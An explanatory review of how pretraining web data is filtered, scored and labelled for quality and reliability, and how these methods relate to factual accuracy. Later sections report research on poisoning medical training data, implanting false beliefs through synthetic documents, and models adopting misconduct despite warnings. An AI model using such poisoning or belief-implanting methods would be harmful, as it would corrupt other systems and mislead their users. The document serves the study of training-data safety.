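| Document | pH (per billion) | pL (per billion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography of a footballer | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Worked explanation of the tides | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The biography is four times as probable as the explanation of the tides under the reference set, but it scores only 0.50 because it is as common on the web as in the reference set. The explanation of the tides is rare in both but much rarer on the web, so it scores higher.

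In principle, a perfect classifier with an accurate reference set could score correct pages far above incorrect ones. Suppose 99% of the reference set's pages about a vaccine are right, compared with 70% of the web's, and the pages are otherwise alike and equally common in both. For a correct page, r would be 0.99/0.70, giving a score of 0.59. For an incorrect page, r would be 0.01/0.30, giving a score of 0.03.

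Real classifiers fall short of this ideal because their inputs leave out most of what makes a claim true or false. A page that claims a vaccine causes a disease and a page that denies it may share nearly all their words. A filter that counts words would give them almost the same score, even if every page in the reference set were correct.

### Grading pages for educational value

Developers can also ask a large language model to grade a sample of pages and train a small model to copy the grades. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text introduced in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Its developers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small model on 410,000 of these grades and used the rest to check it. Running the small model over the full collection of 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of processor time.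 Keeping only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The grading instructions add points one at a time. A page gets its first point for containing some basic information relevant to educational topics. Later points depend on whether it suits a school curriculum, is coherent, stays focused and is easy to follow. The makers focused the instructions on primary and grade school teaching because they did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages.

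None of the criteria mentions accuracy. Llama may still have marked down pages with obvious errors, since they are less useful for teaching. But a clear, well-organised chapter on an abandoned theory of disease could meet every criterion, while an accurate research abstract would lose points for being too advanced. The classifier also changed the mix of topics, with more pages on education and history and fewer on business, law, entertainment and travel.

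The small model can lose information that Llama had. When it sorted pages into those above and below the threshold, its F1 score against Llama's grades was 82%. F1 accounts for both missed pages and false alarms. Here it measures how closely the small model matched Llama, and nobody compared either model's grades with checked facts.

### Why filtering became standard

Filtering spread because it raises benchmark scores. The FineWeb-Edu paper reports results for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. Using the educational pages instead of the unfiltered collection raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

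Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared filters more systematically. They used the same method to train models on differently filtered versions of the same web text, and built a collection called DCLM from the best results. Their main measure is the average score on 22 benchmarks, adjusted so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The table shows some of their results for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

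| Method of selecting pages | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Basic cleaning only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keeping text that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Word-based classifier | 30.2 |

PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it, so it is the closest method in the table to a rating of a source's standing. It was also the only one of these methods that did worse than basic cleaning, so developers who select data by benchmark scores have little reason to consider a source's reputation. This result does not show that weighting by reliability would harm a model, because a page's popularity does not determine whether it is accurate, and the benchmarks do not measure how often a model repeats false claims.

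The choice of reference set had a large effect on benchmark scores. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the classifier used Wikipedia as its reference set, and 41.0 when it used instructions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Wikipedia is probably more accurate, since its editors debate sources while Reddit users only vote on posts. The higher score therefore more likely came from the format of the reference texts, because most benchmarks also consist of questions and answers.

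Adding reputable sources did not help either. When DCLM replaced a third of its filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and StackExchange posts, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. But the same replacement raised the scores of three less strictly filtered collections.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final DCLM collection scored 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 percentage points above the best earlier model with open training data, and the DCLM model took 40% less computing power to train.

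In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined three classifiers. Two were trained to predict the grades that language models gave pages for educational value, and the third was DCLM's. They ranked all pages with each classifier, divided each ranking into 20 bands and gave each page the highest of its three bands. For each band, they continued training a partly trained model on the band's text and measured the model's average score on nine benchmarks. They then grouped the bands into five quality levels by these averages, so "high quality" meant that the text raised benchmark scores.

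An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 59.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for one trained on DCLM. The Nemotron-CC data also included question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from high-scoring pages, so better filtering does not account for the whole gain.

Su and colleagues also compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one monthly web crawl. Both classifiers selected only 10% of the pages that at least one selected. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone selected 35%, and DCLM's alone selected 54%. Filtering with either classifier improves benchmark scores, but the two can't both accurately measure a single property called quality. A developer who used their scores as reliability weights would treat very different pages as reliable depending on the classifier.

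People's judgments of quality also predict benchmark gains poorly. Li and colleagues found human ratings of limited value for choosing training data. For *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists rate paragraphs from four web collections in European languages. The linguists judged 84% of the paragraphs in OSCAR to be proper running text, compared with 79% in CC100. Yet in tests on five languages, models trained on CC100 did best and those trained on OSCAR did worst. The linguists rated the text's form rather than its truth, but the study is another reason not to treat benchmark scores as a general measure of text quality.

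### Removing noise

Developers often describe filtering as a way to find web pages that resemble the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring pages of a large web collection. They varied the reference set and the share of pages kept. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on easy school science questions.

They also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set. For a model that has fully learned its training data, the average loss on the reference set has two parts:

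Loss on reference set = unpredictability of reference set + gap between reference set and training data

The reference set's own unpredictability stays the same whichever pages the developer keeps, so the loss would fall if stricter filtering brought the training data closer to that set. Instead, the loss fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter, except when the benchmark questions themselves were the reference set. With two of the other reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

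This happens because the formula gives higher scores to documents that are less like the web, including those in the reference set itself. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The researchers argue that the low-scoring reference texts are probably of lower quality because they resemble the web, which contains a lot of noise. Discarding pages like these improves benchmark results even though it moves the training data away from the reference set as a whole.

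Another experiment gave stronger evidence that the benefit of filtering doesn't come from imitating the reference set. The researchers filtered the web once, kept the top 20%, and used the result as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1% on the benchmark. They then ran a second filter with the new set as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages scored 53.8%. If the benefit came from imitation, training on the reference set itself should have worked at least as well.

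Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a filter ranks documents by their true quality. One model trains on clean text and another on dirty text, and both then predict new dirty text. A model that learned perfectly would do best after training on the dirty text, because it matches the test. In practice, clean text can be so much easier to learn from that the model trained on it predicts the dirty text better. When this happens, the researchers count the clean text as better.

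They first tried the test on text they had damaged by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on less damaged text usually did better even on more damaged text, as expected if the texts had a true order of quality. Groups of web pages ranked by a quality classifier showed no such order. Models trained on some middle-scoring groups predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those pages did. The researchers suggest that the middle groups may have been more varied.

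Failing this test counts against treating the scores as a scale on which 0.9 is better than 0.7 in any general sense. It doesn't show that the scores are unrelated to truth, because the test concerns how easily a model learns from text. A ranking by truth might fail too, since a false sentence can be as easy to learn from as a true one. A developer can use a filter to discard the worst pages without having a good reason to weight the rest by score.

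Some of what the classifiers learn is irrelevant to quality. One reference set contained unusually short documents, and the classifier learned to score short web pages highly. Restricting the reference set to longer documents did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages used in training.

These findings suggest that a more reliable reference set would not be enough to make a filter select reliable pages. If a developer used only systematic reviews with high-certainty conclusions, the classifier would probably learn to favor structured abstracts, confidence intervals and medical vocabulary. It could then score a fraudulent trial report with all of these features above a correct, plainly written patient leaflet with none of them.

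### The same facts in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style affects quality scores. They had a language model reword 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep every fact, add none, preserve names and dates, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers trained to reproduce language models' grades for educational value.

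| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron-CC, copying Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron-CC, copying Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

After rewording, about 5% to 7% of the pages crossed the usual threshold of 3, depending on the classifier. That is a large share for such a strict filter, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of the tokens in its source collection. Average scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

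One of their examples is a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The original, a chatty first-person account, scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which has a heading and calls the customer "a user", scored 2.76, though it contains no more evidence about the tea. A post that invites readers to reply with their own haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. An exercise on binary code, which already looked like teaching material, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

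Part of this increase may be legitimate, because the grading instructions reward clear and coherent writing. The language model may also have changed some facts by mistake, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that their figures are approximate. But rewording cannot make a page's claims more accurate, so if these scores measured reliability, they should have stayed the same or fallen slightly if the model introduced errors.

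The problem starts with the grades used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked three master's students to grade the same 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those from a version of Llama. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. It still suggests that Llama grades at least some pages generously, and a small model trained to copy Llama's grades will learn to do the same.

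Some developers also routinely reword training data. Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite low-scoring pages in Wikipedia style, which produced 336 billion tokens. This raised the average score on their benchmarks from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2% to 47.1%. They suggest that rewriting may have introduced misinformation, but they did not check the new text for accuracy. A filter that responds strongly to style would be poor at finding such errors, because the rewritten pages have the style it scores highly.

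Experiments across languages raise the same question about style. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the classifiers learned something about meaning that carries over between languages or common features of formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles.

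### Direct tests of factual accuracy

In the most direct comparison between a quality filter and factual accuracy, Gururangan and colleagues found that scores from their version of the GPT-3 filter did not correspond to factuality ratings of news sources. The scores did not correspond to standardised test scores or literary awards either, but they tended to be higher for school newspapers from wealthier areas.

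The filter responded to subject and style. Gururangan and colleagues analysed 10,000 opinion articles from school newspapers, holding other measured features constant. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5. An article could be completely wrong about the election without changing any of these features.

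This is good evidence against using the GPT-3 filter as a measure of reliability, but the ratings cover only news sources, and an unreliable source can publish accurate articles. The result also may not apply to newer classifiers, which use richer inputs than word counts. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier.

Some developers have tried to include accuracy in their scores. *Gaperon* (2025), a project to build French and English language models, lists factual reliability and the use of credible sources among its grading criteria. But its classifier combines all the criteria into one quality label, so good writing could make up for doubtful facts. The classifier also reads at most 512 tokens of each document and processes 20,000 documents a second, which leaves no time to look anything up.

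Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, gave accuracy its own score. They showed pairs of web pages to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked which page was more accurate, with instructions to consider correctness, precision, consistency and unsupported claims. They then trained a classifier to give each page a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which page GPT-4.1-mini would choose:

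Probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

For example, a page that scores 2 points more than another should win 88% of the time. The researchers did the same for five other qualities, including how engaging a page is and how well it is organised. Across all six, their best classifier predicted GPT-4.1-mini's choices with 91.7% accuracy.

Again, this figure measures agreement with a language model. GPT-4.1-mini judged short extracts without checking them against other documents, so it could catch errors about familiar facts but would probably miss a plausible false claim about an obscure subject. The score can also penalise text that nobody would call unreliable. Garrod and colleagues found two clusters of accuracy scores among preschool materials and suggest that fairy tales, which are not meant to be factually accurate, may be the cause.

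The accuracy score correlated only weakly with FineWeb-Edu's score. Across 322 million pages, correlations between the six new scores and FineWeb-Edu's ranged from 0.04 to 0.33, with the highest for suitability for secondary schools. The correlations are probably higher in ordinary web text, because every page in the sample had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, and removing low-scoring pages shrinks correlations. Still, the results suggest that among pages that pass the filter, FineWeb-Edu's score is a poor guide to accuracy as rated by GPT-4.1-mini.

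Garrod and colleagues then kept only pages that scored above the median for accuracy, engagement and organisation. This raised a model's average score on nine benchmarks from 38.1% to 39.0%. In another run, they accidentally loosened the thresholds for accuracy and engagement and tightened the one for organisation, and the average rose to 39.6%. They trained only one model for each selection, so the difference between 39.0% and 39.6% could be chance. The experiment does not isolate the effect of accuracy, and the benchmarks would be a weak test of that effect.

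Most other filters do not measure accuracy. To build the web collection *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave each page nine scores, including scores for writing, coherence, logic, knowledge and safety, but none for whether its claims were true. They kept only pages that passed thresholds for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, which removed about a third of the pages left after earlier cleaning.

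The rules about form in that earlier cleaning can also discard accurate text. A common rule removes pages on which too few characters are letters, because such pages are often garbled. It also removes pages full of mathematical formulas, so CuraWeb relaxed the rule and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from this stage.

False or meaningless text can pass rules about form just as easily. Some website owners use tools that feed nonsense to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, the collection from which FineWeb-Edu came, and found one such page. It contained phrases like "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", yet FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page is negligible, and the filters remove most text of this kind. Poisoning attacks, which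 aim to corrupt a model through its training data, are more worrying because documents from published attacks passed the researchers' reconstructed filters almost as often as clean versions did.

In their experiment on Wikipedia style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style and kept the facts. A developer could test any of these classifiers the opposite way, by taking pages that experts had checked, changing a few important claims from true to false, and leaving the style alone. If the false versions scored almost the same as the true ones, the classifier could still be useful for removing spam and broken text, but its scores could not serve as reliability weights.

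## Removing, down-weighting or labelling unreliable text in training

A developer with trustworthy ratings would still have to decide whether to remove low-rated documents from the corpus, reduce their weight in training, or add the rating as a label that the model processes along with the text.

Suppose ten documents answer the same medical question, three correctly and seven incorrectly, and a rating sorts them into high and low groups. The table shows the probability that the best-fitting model would answer correctly if the rating is right about all ten documents and if it is wrong about all ten.

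| Use of the rating | Rating right | Rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Remove the low group | 100% | 0% |
| Cut the low group's weight to 0.2 | 68% | 8% |
| Label both groups, then ask without a label | 30% | 30% |
| Label both groups, then ask with the "high" label | 100% | 0% |

Removing text rated unreliable helps a lot if the rating is right, but loses the correct answer entirely if the rating is wrong. Down-weighting helps less, but keeps some trace of the correct answer if the rating is wrong. Labelling discards nothing, but it favours the correct answer only if someone adds the "high" label to the question or the model has learned to rely on high-rated sources without one. Real models differ from this ideal, so only experiments can show how well each method works.

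### Removing documents

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), the largest published study of data curation at the time, tested filters for toxicity and quality. The researchers trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two public text collections. Some versions left out toxic text, which a classifier had scored as profane, insulting or threatening. Others left out text that scored badly on the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM model. This classifier favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The researchers then trained each model further on a range of tasks, including 30 sets of questions, and compared it with a model pretrained on unfiltered text.

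Removing toxic text made the models produce less of it but also made them worse at answering questions. Removing low-quality text improved their answers, despite leaving less training data, but increased toxic output. Toxic documents in these collections tended to have higher quality scores than non-toxic ones, which helps explain these results. Books were the most toxic source and also contained a lot of high-quality text.

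Filtering training data for one property therefore changes others. If a reliability filter kept medical journals and removed forums, it would remove much of the everyday language patients use to describe symptoms, and the model might then misread their questions. The best models in the study were trained on every source, including those with little connection to the test questions. But neither filter checked facts, so the experiment does not show how removing false text would affect a model's errors.

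### How little false text does harm

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

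False text should be measured against the other text on its topic rather than the whole corpus, because a model's answer to a question depends mostly on the text about that question. If a medical topic took up 0.01% of a corpus, false text amounting to one token in 100,000 (0.001%) could make up a tenth of the training text on that topic.

The same reasoning may explain why benchmarks did not detect the harm. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and two of them concern the affected topic. A model that gets both wrong because of the false text scores only 0.2 percentage points lower, which is hard to distinguish from chance differences between training runs.

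These results suggest that removal would have to be very thorough. If 1% of a corpus were medically false and a filter caught 99% of that text, the remaining falsehoods would make up 0.01% of the corpus, ten times the share in the experiment. They would probably do less harm than this comparison implies, because ordinary errors are spread over many topics and the corpus often contains correct text on the same points. But a filter can be very accurate overall and still leave a model with a wrong answer on a topic that few documents cover.

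Alber and colleagues also tried to catch errors after training by comparing the model's responses with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. This kind of check doesn't require anyone to rate the training corpus, but it is limited to subjects in the database.

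### Keeping bad text to make correction easier

Removing text can also make a model worse at recognising what the developer wants it to avoid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that Longpre's models became worse at identifying toxic text when filters had removed it from their training data. Li and Chen's team tested whether including some toxic text in pretraining would make toxic output easier to suppress later.

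The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the training data. After pretraining, they used steering, which means finding a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activations the opposite way as the model generates text. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on one set of test prompts.

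| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before steering but much less toxic afterwards. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, but weak steering did little damage to either model, so the middle column gives the fairest comparison. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, and rose again with more. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers, a common method, also worked better on the 10% model, which had a toxicity score of 27 compared with 39 for the clean model.

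Li and colleagues explain this by how distinctly the model represents toxicity. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions for, so their directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

Entanglement of i = maximum over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The entanglement measure uses each feature's direction, scaled to length 1. It is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Steering along a highly entangled direction changes other features too. In very small test models, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. The activations of the larger models trained on 4chan also made it easier to tell toxic from harmless text.

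Li and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other features. It might extend to falsehood, since researchers first proposed steering as a way to reduce a model's false statements and have found directions related to truthfulness. A model trained on popular myths alongside corrections might represent the difference more clearly than one trained without the myths.

But falsehood often can't be seen in the wording, the way toxicity usually can. A model can tell a false claim from a true one only if it has learned something else that contradicts the false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented claims and found that the models often represented them internally much as they represented genuine knowledge. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Steering such a model towards whatever it represents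 as true would leave plausible falsehoods in place, which users are least likely to notice.

Longpre and colleagues also found that models did worse on tasks whose text was older or newer than their pretraining data, and that substantial further training did not make up the difference. Outdated text is not the same as false text, but it is closer to false text than abusive text is. The 4chan result is therefore weak support for deliberately keeping medical falsehoods in a corpus.

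### Training with a label before each document

Labelling keeps unreliable text in the training data but marks where it came from. In metadata conditioning, the developer puts information about a document, such as its web address, before the text. Adding a label c changes the training loss for document d from −log p(d) to −log p(d | c), where p(d | c) is the document's probability given its label. The model isn't trained to predict the label itself.

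*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a labelling method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of the website it came from. The last 10%, the "cooldown", uses text without labels, because models trained only on labelled text do worse when the label is missing. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A conventionally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33% less data.

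One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, contains questions about common misconceptions. MeCo raised the score on it from 35.2% to 38.5%, but two conventional models, one trained on more data and the other on more strictly selected data, both scored 37.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Labelling may have improved the model in general without making it particularly resistant to misconceptions.

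Gao and colleagues also found that putting a label before a question can change a model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, their model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with the address of 4chan. This resembles the last row of the first table, where a question with the "high" label gets the answers of high-rated sources. But made-up addresses also worked, so the model can respond to the words in an address whether or not the site has a record of accuracy.

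The benefit remained when meaningless codes replaced the addresses during training. The researchers conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A reliability grade groups documents much more coarsely, since thousands of unrelated websites would share a grade.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared labels giving a page's full web address, its score for educational value, or its topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Nine in ten documents had a label. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, without labels at test time. "Long prompts" include five worked examples before each question.

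| Label in training | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |

With long prompts, the model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the conventional model's performance after 100 billion. Quality scores did not speed up training, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the benefit. Fan and colleagues also did not reproduce the gain from MeCo, whose recipe scored 46.7% with long prompts, the same as training without labels. They suggest that differences in the data, models and testing software may be responsible.

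The failure of quality scores is some evidence against labelling text with reliability grades, but the test was a hard one for the scores. FineWeb-Edu had already excluded low-scoring pages, so the remaining scores varied little. A classifier had also computed them from the text alone, so they added nothing that the model could not in principle work out from the page. A web address adds outside information, as would a grade from someone who had checked the source's claims.

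### When labels make a model worse

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) investigated why the benefit of labelling depends on prompt length in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial languages so they would know exactly what each label revealed. Each language had five levels of grammatical rules with two options at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal the options chosen at one, three or all five levels. For the models trained with labels, half of the training sentences had labels and half had blanks.

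The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

| Levels revealed by labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts and recovered on longer ones. To see why, we can split the prediction of a continuation x into two parts:

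p(x | prompt) = sum over all labels c of p(c | prompt) × p(x | prompt, c)

The first factor is a guess about what kind of document the prompt came from, and the second is a prediction of how such a document would continue. Labels make the second easier to learn. But a model that often gets the document type from a label gets less training in inferring it from the text, and it does badly when a short prompt contains few clues. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to identify the grammar from the models' activations. With five-token prompts, they were much less successful for models trained with detailed labels.

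The grammars are far simpler than natural language, so a short medical question probably wouldn't cause such a collapse. The formula also shows that, however long the prompt is, even a perfect guess about the kind of document reflects how common each kind is, not how accurate it is. If a certain wording of a question about a herbal remedy appears mostly on websites that sell the remedy, a well-trained model will predict the answer those websites give.

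### Whether models absorb more from sources with a good record

Labels would be more useful if models learned on their own which labels accompany accurate text and then absorbed more from text with those labels. A model absorbs a claim if it later answers related questions as though the claim were true.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases and wrote short definitions linking aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings, so the model could know nothing about the tags in advance.

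In the first stage of training, the model also received questions and answers about the aliases. If a definition tagged reliable linked the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers fitted Cleopatra, so the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If a definition tagged unreliable linked an alias to Socrates, the answers fitted someone else. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. Because this stage had no questions, the model could not reduce its training loss by treating the tags differently.

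The model nevertheless answered later questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", based on 20 repetitions. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

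The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of its aliases and the unreliable tag for 5%, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers contradicted the wrong ones. A fixed reliability prior has the same weakness, because it favours a usually reliable source even when that source is wrong.

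One possible explanation involves gradients, the directions in which a piece of text pushes the model's parameters during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradient from each new definition with the gradients from correct answers about the same alias. They aligned more closely when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition also moved the model towards the correct answers. The researchers think this is only part of the explanation. They were also puzzled that the model did even better on direct questions about names when the definitions had a completely new tag. That could mean the model had mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag.

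Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with named sources in *Taken out of context*. Two sources gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and unattributed examples agreed with one source more often than the other. In every condition, the trained model gave the answer of the source that these examples supported more often.

Both experiments used artificial data. There is some evidence from real models, but it is less direct. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) found in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM-2 models agreed more with fact-checkers as they got larger, with accuracy rising from near chance to as much as 80%. The larger models may have learned which publishers to follow, or just more facts. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text have credibility priors for eight news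 outlets that partly match the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check. This concerns how a trained model judges an outlet it is shown, which may have little to do with how much it learns from that outlet in training.

### Training on text marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether an explicit warning that a document was false would stop Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, from absorbing it, as it should if models took source labels fully into account. For each invented claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a false report about a golfer's career, to egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

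In one version, every generated document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the statement also identified which parts were false. These warnings reduced the model's uptake of egregious claims but had little or no effect on its uptake of other claims. The model easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked it directly whether they were trustworthy, so the warnings didn't fail because it misunderstood them.

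The apparent authority of the documents made no difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to mention well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none, and the model absorbed the claims equally well each time. Replacing technical language with plain language reduced uptake on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered more whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another.

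A later study by Mayne and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), also found that models can learn false claims from documents that label them as false. The study named this effect "Negation Neglect". One of its false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Models trained on about 10,000 documents absorbed the claim even though emphatic denials appeared before and after each document. Similarly, models trained on examples of misconduct marked as forbidden adopted the misconduct almost as often as models trained on the same examples without the marks.

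In Penman's experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on documents with warnings identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time across four tests. When the documents had no warnings, the average was 15%, so the warnings did not help.

### Why a tag can work when a warning fails

These findings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured whether a model absorbs somewhat more from one source than from another, while Slocum and colleagues measured whether it repeats a claim at all. In the tag experiment, a bad record reduced the model's uptake of unreliable definitions but did not prevent it.

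Repetition can hide a difference in how much a model trusts its sources. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 100 in favour of a claim. Each document from a trusted source doubles the odds, and each document from a distrusted source multiplies them by 1.5. After ten documents, the model gives the claim a probability of 91% in the first case and 37% in the second. After 40 documents, both probabilities are above 99.9%. Training doesn't follow such a neat rule, but 40,000 documents making the same claim could easily outweigh a modest reduction in trust.

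In the first stage of the tag experiment, the model could predict the answers better by relying on definitions with the reliable tag, so training rewarded it for treating the tags differently. By contrast, the words after a warning still described Sheeran's victory, so the model reduced its loss by predicting them, and no later text rewarded it for denying the claim.

This explanation is incomplete. Real institutions have a long record in the pretraining data, so if models readily apply what they have learned about sources, mentioning these institutions should have increased uptake, but it did not. Repetition may have hidden the effect here as well, or models may learn less about sources from ordinary text than from thousands of definitions with perfectly consistent tags. An experiment that varied both the number of documents and the source's record could help decide between these explanations.

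To work, a reliability label has to affect what the model learns to produce. Slocum and colleagues achieved this with training conversations that began by stating that a set of facts was false and instructing the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not repeat the false claims. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, which is a drawback for pretraining, where most text is documents.

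Penman instead changed the training updates, using a small additional network called Goggles that adjusts the gradients while the model trains on documents without warnings. Penman trained this network so that a model using it would give the same answers as a copy that had been told the documents were fictional. The network then worked on new documents without further adjustment. Models trained with it identified the claims as fictional between 76% and 94% of the time, depending on the test, and did about as well as before on two general benchmarks. Training the network took 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Penman tested it only on an 8-billion-parameter model and only in finetuning, the further training of a finished model, so its effect in pretraining is unknown.

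Teaching a model to use reliability grades would also be harder than teaching it that a text is fictional. If the evidence for a treatment is of very low certainty, the model should learn what researchers have claimed and that nobody knows whether it is true. Penman's method isn't limited to labelling text as fiction, since a second version trained models to attribute the documents to an AI safety evaluation. A developer could try the same with example answers that describe a claim as uncertain, but would first need examples for each grade and a way to check that the model didn't become equally doubtful about well-established facts.

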